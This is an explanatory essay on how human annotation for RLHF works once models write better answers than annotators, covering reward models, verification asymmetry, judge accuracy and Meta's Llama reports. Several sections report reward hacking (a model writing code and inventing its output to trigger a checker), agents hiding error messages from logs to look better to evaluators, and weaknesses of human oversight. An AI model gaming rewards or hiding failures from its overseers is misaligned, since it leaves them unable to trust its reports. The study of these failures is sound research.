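# What human annotators should do once models write better answers than they can

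## How human labels train a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict each next word in a huge body of writing, mostly from the web. This stage gives the model fluency and much knowledge, but does not train it to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had been through only the first stage, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped.

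Much of that later training has relied on annotators, people paid to produce or judge data for training or testing a model. Some are generalists and some are experts in a field such as medicine or law. This practice began when people wrote better answers than models did. Lambert writes that within one or two years of early chat models such as GPT-3.5, models were far better than people at generating answers. What each kind of label does in training determines which annotation jobs people can still do well.

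### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account. It describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and picked them with a screening test. Suppose the prompt is "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old."

Annotators first write demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate. The developers then continue the next-word training on these demonstrations alone, which makes the annotators' wording more probable. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

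Next, the model writes its own answers. One answer might be that people flew to the moon in a big rocket and walked about on it, while another might begin with the fact that the moon is a natural satellite. An annotator reads both and records which is better, and this judgment is called a comparison. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, because ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. This stage covered 33,000 prompts.

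The final stage of training generates more answers than any team could read, so the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers in place of the annotators. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training raises the number for answers that annotators chose and lowers it for those they rejected.

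In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage. Annotators preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the new model had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

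Reinforcement learning trains a model to exploit errors in the reward model, which stands in for human judgment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on video games and simulated robots before anyone applied it to chatbots. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of failure. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model being trained drifted from its starting point.

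### From comparisons to scores

The link between verdicts and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If the rocket answer scores 1.5 and the satellite answer 0.5, the difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 lead to the same prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds of one beating the other.

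During training, the reward model's penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks the rocket answer and 1.31 if the annotator picks the satellite answer. In the second case, training changes the two scores nearly three times as strongly. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict annotators' choices.

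The formula uses only annotators' choices, so it doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If annotators regularly choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and reinforcement learning produces more answers like it. Occasional random mistakes do less harm because they go in both directions and partly cancel out. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Without that assumption, the formula implies that people almost never choose the worse answer when the gap in quality is large.

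The formula also scores every answer on one scale, so it cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) refers to several well-documented problems with the formula, but according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is still the common choice.

### The annotator's possible jobs

In the classic pipeline, annotators do two jobs, writing and ranking. Developers can also ask for several others, and the jobs demand quite different things from annotators.

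| Job | What the annotator produces | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A demonstration | Knowing the answer and setting it out well, from a blank page |
| Ranking | A comparison of two or more answers | Telling which answer is better, without having to produce either |
| Editing | A corrected version of a model's answer | Finding the faults and knowing how to repair them |
| Critiquing | A critique: a written account of what is wrong | Finding the faults and explaining them |
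| Checking steps | A verdict on each step of a solution | Following the reasoning closely enough to see where it breaks |
| Writing criteria or tests | A rubric (a list of weighted criteria for one task) or a checker (a program that decides mechanically whether an answer passes) | Knowing what a good answer must contain before seeing one |
| Auditing | A second verdict on a sample of labels from other people or from models | Being more reliable than the source of those labels, or having more time and evidence |

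*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, includes a mistranslation that shows how much annotation jobs differ in what they convey. The Portuguese sentence means that the best food in the world is Portuguese, but the model translated it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A score of 0.7 doesn't identify either mistake. An editor would change "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is". A professional translator marking errors would label "worst" a major accuracy error and "are" a minor fluency error. An annotator who can't read Portuguese could correct the grammar, but would then pass on a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original.

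People find it hard to score single answers consistently, even though this looks like the easiest labeling task. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly for that reason. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare each pair of short video clips. Step-checking is slower and narrower. Lambert explains that the usual labels are +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. A step can get +1 even when the solution as a whole is not getting closer to an answer.

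### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy and agreement are easy to confuse as measures of an annotator's work. Accuracy is how often the annotator's verdicts match gold labels, which are verdicts that researchers treat as correct because they come from a source more reliable than the judge being tested. Agreement is how often annotators' verdicts match one another. Reports on training data often give only agreement, which is much easier to measure because it needs no gold labels.

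Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had produced none of it agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. They also tested how well reward models predicted annotators' choices. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose judgments they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. The paper calls these last two figures accuracy, but they too measure agreement, because the predictions are checked against annotators' choices.

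Annotators can agree often without being accurate. Suppose every question has a right answer, and two annotators each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% is therefore equally consistent with annotators who are right about 84% of the time and annotators who are right about 16% of the time. People's errors also tend not to be independent, so a whole team can agree on a wrong answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who lack expertise in a subject often share the same misconceptions about it.

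Low agreement is ambiguous too. It may mean that annotators are careless or out of their depth, or that they want different things.

### Questions of fact and questions of preference

Lambert asked two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and set the results side by side. Which poem is better depends only on what readers think, whereas the question of who is president of the United States has an answer regardless of anyone's opinion. An annotator can be mistaken about a factual question, and a model that knows more may be more reliable. But people are the authority on what they want, and writing better verse than an annotator doesn't make a model a better judge of which poem that annotator likes.

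Preference questions made up a large part of the early work. About 57% of the prompts in OpenAI's dataset were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while only about 18% were for classification or question answering.

This authority has limits. OpenAI's annotators had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what an unknown customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to human values in general. The labels also depended on the annotators' instructions, which were to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

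Most real prompts mix questions of fact with questions of taste. An explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, for example, involves both the year it happened, 1969, and how much detail about rockets to include. An annotator comparing two answers gives a single judgment that covers both. Lambert warns that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong. A charming answer with the wrong date can therefore win, and the label doesn't record why.

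### Imitation and the writers' level

A model learning to imitate demonstrations gets its best training score when it reproduces what the annotators would have written, including their errors. This tends to keep it near their level. If the model already answers better than the annotators, imitating them makes its answers worse.

A model can outperform the people whose data it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. Players blunder in different ways, so picking the model's most probable move works much like a majority vote and leaves out most individual blunders.

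Abreu and colleagues reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about it and held random false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small model, was trained on the writings of 100 such experts and answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. For any one fact, roughly 20 experts gave the true answer and the rest gave many different false ones, so the truth was the most common answer. When the model drew its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

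The gain depends on writers making different errors. If most of them make the same mistake, it becomes the most common answer and the model learns to imitate it. Abreu and colleagues describe another way a model can gain, even when many people share a misconception. People write mostly about what they know, so lawyers supply most of the text on law, and a model trained on the work of varied specialists can learn more than any one of them knows. It is much less clear what a model gains from demonstrations by people who know less than it does and make the same mistakes.

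Judging is another way to get a model past the writers' level, because the model produces the answers and the person only has to recognise the better one. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate a backflip with such a body, and it was unclear how to write a formula that would reward one, but anyone can see in two seconds whether the robot has succeeded. But when the answer is a long proof or a contract, the person may miss a flaw, and the reward model learns from that person's verdict. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), as quoted in notes on the essay, that relying on a human expert to judge each action in advance usually puts "an impenetrable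 ceiling" on performance.

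## Theory: when judging is easier than writing

Ranking can train a model to write better answers than its annotators can only if they recognise good answers that they could not have written. Judging an answer must therefore be easier than writing one. Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on the 2017 experiments, defends this principle in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* with the example of a large program. People are bad at finding every bug in such a program, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

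### Where checking is cheaper and where it is not

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a filled grid in a minute or two by making sure no digit repeats in a row, column or box. Most deep-research tasks are also easier to check than to solve, and the gap widens as they get harder, according to *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025). A person might open hundreds of web pages to find the one video game that fits a list of clues, but needs only a few searches to confirm a suggested title. An annotator can also check a cited fact easily by opening the source and reading the passage.

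Preparation can make checking even easier. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and that thorough tests spare a reviewer from reading code line by line. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, but can then use them to check any number of answers.

Many tasks lack the short test that all of these have. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. This may rarely matter in practice, because a customer who can't follow a program can ask for a plainer one. Annotators can do the same only if they notice that they can't follow the answer.

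Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often means adding them again. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which is about research done with AI agents, claims that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, argues that a person of modest skill can oversee a model when a bounded check exists, but that otherwise overseeing the work takes the same competence as doing it.

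Checking an answer can also be harder than writing it. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, and that anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. An annotator who rates the diet today is rating how sensible it sounds. An answer can also omit something important even if every sentence in it is true. If an answer about two medicines leaves out a dangerous interaction, only a reader who already knows about the interaction will notice that the warning is missing.

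Long arguments with one hidden flaw have received the most study. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested a method of scalable oversight, research on how a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger model. Two people argued for opposite answers to a physics question, and a judge chose between them. The debater with the wrong answer could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The opponent knew that the conclusion was false, but not which step was wrong.

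Suppose such an argument has 200 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge sees ten correct steps, just as in a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell flawed arguments from sound ones without checking nearly every step. Leike's example avoids this difficulty because a model has already found the bug, and confirming one reported flaw takes much less work than confirming that an answer has none.

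### When a verdict beats accepting everything

Even a judge who catches many errors can do worse than no judge at all. Suppose a model's answers are wrong with probability q. Accepting all of them gives an accuracy of 1 − q, which is the deference baseline. A judge now reads each answer and rejects a share d of the wrong ones (the detection rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). The verdict is correct when the judge rejects a wrong answer or accepts a right one, so the judge's accuracy is

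qd + (1 − q)(1 − f).

This exceeds the baseline by qd − (1 − q)f, which is the share of answers that are errors the judge catches, minus the share that are good answers the judge rejects. The difference is positive only if

q > f / (d + f).

Following a judge who catches half of the errors and rejects a tenth of the good answers is better than accepting every answer only if the model is wrong more than 16.7% of the time (0.1/0.6). Below that threshold, following the judge does more harm than good. The table gives the results for 1,000 answers.

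| Model's error rate | Errors caught | Good answers rejected | Accuracy when following the judge | Deference baseline | Share of rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 78% | 70% | 68% |
| 5% | 25 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 88% | 95% | 21% |
| 1% | 5 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 89.6% | 99% | 5% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row, but as the model improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more good answers to reject by mistake. To break even, this judge would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2.6% for a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and to about 0.5% for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

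When 5% of the model's answers are wrong, the judge's verdicts are still useful, though not as final decisions. The judge flags 120 answers, of which 25 (21%) are wrong, about four times the rate among all the answers. A more reliable expert who re-examined only those 120 could find half of the model's errors while reading 12% of its output.

The threshold is also correct only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold becomes f/(kd + f). With k = 10, it falls from 16.7% to about 2%, so a judge whose verdicts would make results worse on trivia questions may be well worth following on drug doses.

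The detection rate depends on the model under review. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checking, reports that one checker without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, that drop would raise the threshold from about 13% to 37%. The stronger model also makes fewer errors, so q falls while the threshold rises. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues that show the same pattern in mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning in language. These results are for machine judges, but a person faces the same difficulty if the remaining errors are the plausible ones.

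A weak judge is also a poor substitute for gold labels when developers want to measure a model. They can have the judge score many answers, obtain gold labels for a few, and use those to correct the judge's bias. But Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that any such correction can at most halve the number of gold labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model.

### What a weak verdict can still teach

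A judge doesn't have to be as accurate to train the model as to overrule it, because training only requires that right answers receive more reward than wrong ones on average. The judge in the example meets this requirement whatever the model's error rate, since it accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that the direction of learning depends, in the terms used here, on d − f, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The model improves if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. They tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards, and its performance turned from improvement to decline where the theory predicted. The example judge has a d − f of 0.4, so its verdicts could still train the model in the right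 direction, even though using them as final decisions would cut accuracy from 95% to 88%.

In this theory, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. Experiments have been less consistent. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which in theory should only have delayed its learning.

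The less accurate a judge is, the more verdicts are needed for an equally clear result. If a correct verdict counts as +1 and an incorrect one as −1, a judge who is right with probability p contributes 2p − 1 on average, which is 0.8 at 90% accuracy and 0.2 at 60%. The random error in an average of n verdicts shrinks as 1/√n, so a judge who is 60% accurate needs about 16 times as many verdicts as one who is 90% accurate. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)². At 55% accuracy it is 64 times the number needed at 90%, and at 50% no number is enough.

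### Errors that more labels cannot fix

The calculation assumes that errors are random, so that correct verdicts outnumber incorrect ones on every pair. But some pairs mislead most people, such as the earlier example of a confident wrong answer beside a hesitant right one. Suppose each annotator has only a 40% chance of choosing the right answer in that case. Adding annotators then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 15% of the time with 25 annotators and about 2% of the time with 101.

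If 60% of annotators prefer the wrong answer, the Bradley–Terry formula scores that answer about 0.41 higher than the right one. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how far reinforcement learning exploits such errors, using two small models learning to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could put chosen faults into the program that awarded the rewards. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. A program that rejected correct answers in one format also only delayed learning, because the models stopped using that format.

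Systematically approving wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word and its reasoning stayed mostly correct, but it stopped improving too early. When the trigger word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% in that case, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Training could collapse even when the checker approved very few wrong answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training predicts the outcome poorly. An annotator who consistently trusts a confident tone or a tidy layout gives the model the same kind of trigger.

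Persistent errors do not always have such large effects. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming tasks with about three tests each, weak enough to accept the same wrong programs every time. Other copies learned from roughly a hundred different tests per task. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the measured reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with more tests. The models already wrote these wrong programs before training, and did not write them more often over 400 training steps. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The two studies suggest that an approved error does most harm when the model can easily learn to produce it systematically.

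### Why reviewers look less when errors are rare

So far we have assumed that the judge has a fixed detection rate, but people can choose how hard to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of how much time AI saves, models that choice. If an answer contains an error, a reviewer who spends V minutes looking finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an error the reviewer misses takes up c minutes later.

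Another minute of checking is worthwhile while the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the saving c − R, comes to more than one minute. The chance falls as the search goes on without success. The best moment to stop is when the probability of a remaining error reaches κ/(c − R). A model with error rate q therefore deserves

V = κ ln(q / q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R),

and no checking at all if q is below q†.

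Lijo's example assumes that an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and that one that escapes loses 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. If the model errs 10% of the time, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each answer and will catch 92% of the errors. If it errs 1% of the time, the reviewer should spend less than a minute and will catch only 15%. In both cases 0.85% of answers go out with an error, so over this range a better model saves reviewing time but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work.

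That reviewer knows the error rate and bears the consequences of mistakes. A reviewer who thinks the model errs 1% of the time, when it actually errs 10% of the time, will also stop checking within a minute and will miss errors in 8.5% of answers. An annotator who loses nothing when they miss an error has even less reason to check, and may consider far less checking sufficient than the developer does.

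Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up the original numbers at a stated cost. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. The results fitted one prediction less well, because the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, while the formula predicts gradual change.

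The experiment gives no direct evidence about people, as Lijo acknowledges. But psychologists have long known that people searching for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Workload may add to the problem. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a better model lets one person produce many more plausible pieces of work, each of which someone must still check.

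Auditors need to check many answers before they can decide that a model no longer needs checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, they would have to examine about 350 answers of the same kind and find no errors.

### Judging from a partial view

Even a careful, expert annotator can give the wrong verdict if they can't see the evidence. This happens more often as models act as agents, running commands and reading web pages before they report back. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analysed what models learn from people who see only part of the models' actions.

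In one example, an agent has to install a software package, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. When the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the evaluator values a failed installation at −5 and a skipped one at 0, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a log with no mention of the package means a hidden failure. The evaluator then scores that log at −0.5 and an honest error message at −5, so training on these scores rewards the agent for hiding the failure.

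The opposite suspicion causes a different problem, in which the agent does sound work but wastes effort on proving it. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who takes silence to mean that the agent did nothing will give it a low rating, so the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the model looks better to the evaluator partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the model less, but the model actually performs worse. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

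They proved that ordinary training on partial views leads to at least one of the two whenever the behaviour it favours is not truly best and the truly best behaviour does not look best to the evaluator. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained model has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so this difference is larger for the trained model, which means the overestimate is higher, the underestimate is lower, or both.

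Annotators' beliefs can distort their labels even when they see everything. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a skilled driver and disastrous for a poor one, so the right label depends on how well the car will drive after training. In their experiment, changing what participants believed about the agent's abilities changed their preferences. They also show that, in a simple case, an annotator who misjudges the value of one action by δ causes a loss of at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, so the loss is at most 10δ when γ = 0.9.

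Developers could try to correct for what evaluators cannot see. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training failed, and gave the learning method an exact account of the evaluator's beliefs. The method then found the best behaviour in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a version of the hidden-error example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the method cannot learn from any number of verdicts that the evaluator values the two differently. Real evaluators' beliefs are also much harder to determine than simulated ones.

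Lang and colleagues also mention the option of combining many cheap verdicts based on partial views with a few expensive ones from people who see everything. But a complete record is not enough for those people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with serious consequences.

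## Laboratories' reports: from writing to ranking and editing

Between 2020 and 2024, several developers published detailed accounts of their work with annotators. Over those years they relied less on answers that people wrote and more on people's judgments of models' answers. Their models were much weaker than today's, so the papers are dated, but they explain why the annotators' job changed. Developers have since published far less about their annotators.

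### Summaries and early assistants

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. The people who wrote the posts had also summarised them, which gave the models examples to imitate. Annotators then compared pairs of summaries. The team trained a reward model on 64,832 of these comparisons and used it to improve the models' summaries.

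Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons between summaries over the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, won 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model, also trained on comparisons, still won about 65% of the time after the team adjusted for its longer summaries.

These summaries were easy to judge because an annotator could read the whole post and check the summary against it. One post came from a young man who was about to cycle to the beach with a woman he had met at a festival. In his own summary, he wrote that he was terrified and asked what to bring. The model's version added that this was his first ever date and that he was going by bicycle. The writers were ordinary Reddit users, so these results don't show that the models could beat skilled writers. Human-written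 summaries were also weak in a standard collection of news articles, where annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary.

Because annotators in an earlier project had favoured summaries that the researchers considered poor, Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. The annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team had defined a good summary as one that the researchers would judge good, so the 77% measures how well annotators learned the researchers' standards. The team also warned that more powerful models would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

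OpenAI extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds with InstructGPT, whose demonstrations and rankings are described above. Annotators also had to write many of the first prompts, because customers seldom gave GPT-3 direct instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to score each answer from 1 to 7 and record faults such as invented facts. At first the team also asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

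*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys what developers have published about six families of models, including who the annotators were. About half of OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. OpenAI had chosen them partly because their rankings matched those of its researchers. A separate group, which produced no training data, took no screening test, yet its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened annotators did.

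Anthropic's early annotators did even less writing. According to Chalkidis, American crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose which one to continue with. They could also edit a reply. Anthropic published about 160,000 of these comparisons. It did not select workers for agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

### Llama 2: demonstrations lose their lead

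*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the change at Meta in most detail. Meta had millions of public examples of prompts and answers, but many were poor or too similar to one another. It got better results by setting the public examples aside and using far fewer from its own vendors. Annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer, such as a poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements. Reviewers then approved each answer, made small corrections or sent it back with comments.

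Meta stopped collecting handwritten demonstrations after 27,540. The team had examined 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with those of a model trained on such demonstrations, and was surprised to find that the model's were "often competitive". It then put more of its annotation effort into comparisons, and eventually collected 1,418,091, or about 51 for every demonstration.

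Candidates for this work had to pass four tests:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style
- 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and answer writing, with at least 80% agreement with Meta's criteria
- 31 questions on judging answers, with the same preferences as Meta's team on more than 26
- written answers to at least six prompts, with an average score above 4

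These tests select people who write well and share Meta's standards. Touvron and colleagues don't describe any test of specialist knowledge or of a candidate's ability to find a mistake in a convincing answer.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and chose one. The annotator then rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, with the last option also used when the annotator was unsure. Meta collected these labels in weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 136,729 in the tenth. It kept collecting comparisons of the newest models' answers because a reward model trained only on older answers can quickly lose accuracy.

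Annotators compared answers for safety separately and also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of these pairs, both answers were unsafe, which a comparison alone would not have shown.

#### More and more near ties

As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose. Over 14 batches, the share of pairs that they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. The reward model for helpfulness also had more trouble predicting their choices when the answers were close:

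| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | How often the reward model predicted the choice |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

A coin toss would get 50%. As in OpenAI's work, these figures measure agreement with annotators.

Touvron and colleagues attribute the near ties to annotators choosing between two equally good answers. That may be right for many pairs, especially where the difference is a matter of taste. But annotators would also rate a pair as nearly tied if one answer contained a serious error that they couldn't see. Only a more reliable judge could tell these cases apart. Comparisons as a whole were still useful, though, since the reward model kept improving as Meta added more of them, with no sign of levelling off.

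Agreement figures are also hard to interpret when the model changes. In Meta's safety tests, three annotators rated each answer, and they agreed more on models that rarely broke the rules than on models that often did. A rise in agreement may therefore mean the answers have become easier to rate.

#### Can people judge what they couldn't write?

Many of the Llama 2 researchers initially preferred demonstrations, because a whole answer contains more information than a verdict, but by the end they wrote that "supervised data may no longer be the gold standard". Even good annotators write some poor answers, and a model trained on their work learns to imitate those too. The researchers thought that people are more consistent when they compare answers, so the reward model soon learns to give the worst answers low scores. The model may also write in ways that the best annotators would not have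 thought of. The researchers argued that people can still judge the results, just as people who aren't accomplished artists can appreciate and criticise art.

They hypothesized that this kind of training is the main reason models surpass annotators at some writing tasks, but the check of 180 examples is too small and informal to establish this. They also claimed that training on demonstrations can't make a model write better than the most skilled annotators. This is too strong, since the chess experiments described earlier produced a model that sometimes played better than every player it had imitated.

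The comparison with art fits questions of preference better than questions of fact, and Llama 2's annotators judged both with the same four ratings.

Meta also paid more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud, to try to make the models produce harmful answers. With the smallest model, each person at first found an average of 1.8 successful prompts an hour. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate fell to 0.45. Each failure then took four times as long to find, but the search still exposed weaknesses that Meta could not have found by having people choose between two safe answers.

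### Llama 3: editing the better answer

A year later, Meta added an editing step, which it describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators still compared two answers, but Meta now encouraged them to improve the one they preferred, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to change. For some prompts, the reward model could then learn from three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

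Editing is less demanding than writing a demonstration, since most of the text is already there. But the fixed order is correct only if every edit is an improvement. If an annotator mistakenly changes a true statement to a false one, the false version is ranked highest.

Meta repeated the process six times and asked for more complex prompts as the model improved. It also stopped training on near ties, keeping only pairs in which annotators had called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". This filter prevents the reward model from learning random choices between equally good answers, but it also discards any pair whose only real difference is an error that annotators don't notice.

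By this time, models wrote most of the data for this stage of training. For each prompt from an annotator, Llama 3 typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers, the reward model picked the best, and Meta used that answer as a demonstration. Annotators, who had once written such demonstrations themselves, now helped to select them through the judgments used to train the reward model.

Meta used models to write more than 2.7 million programming examples, because this was cheaper than human annotation and not limited by the annotators' expertise. It also used model-written data for long documents, because it judged human annotation largely impractical when the reading was so slow and tedious. In languages other than English, linguists and native speakers supplied only 2.4% of the demonstration data, mostly prompts. For mathematics, Meta looked for skills the model lacked and asked people to write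 questions that would teach those skills.

Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did not improve when it trained on its own programming answers, and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the model's programs and tests and returned any errors to the model for correction. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model revised them. The information the model lacked came from running the code, so no annotator had to read the code.

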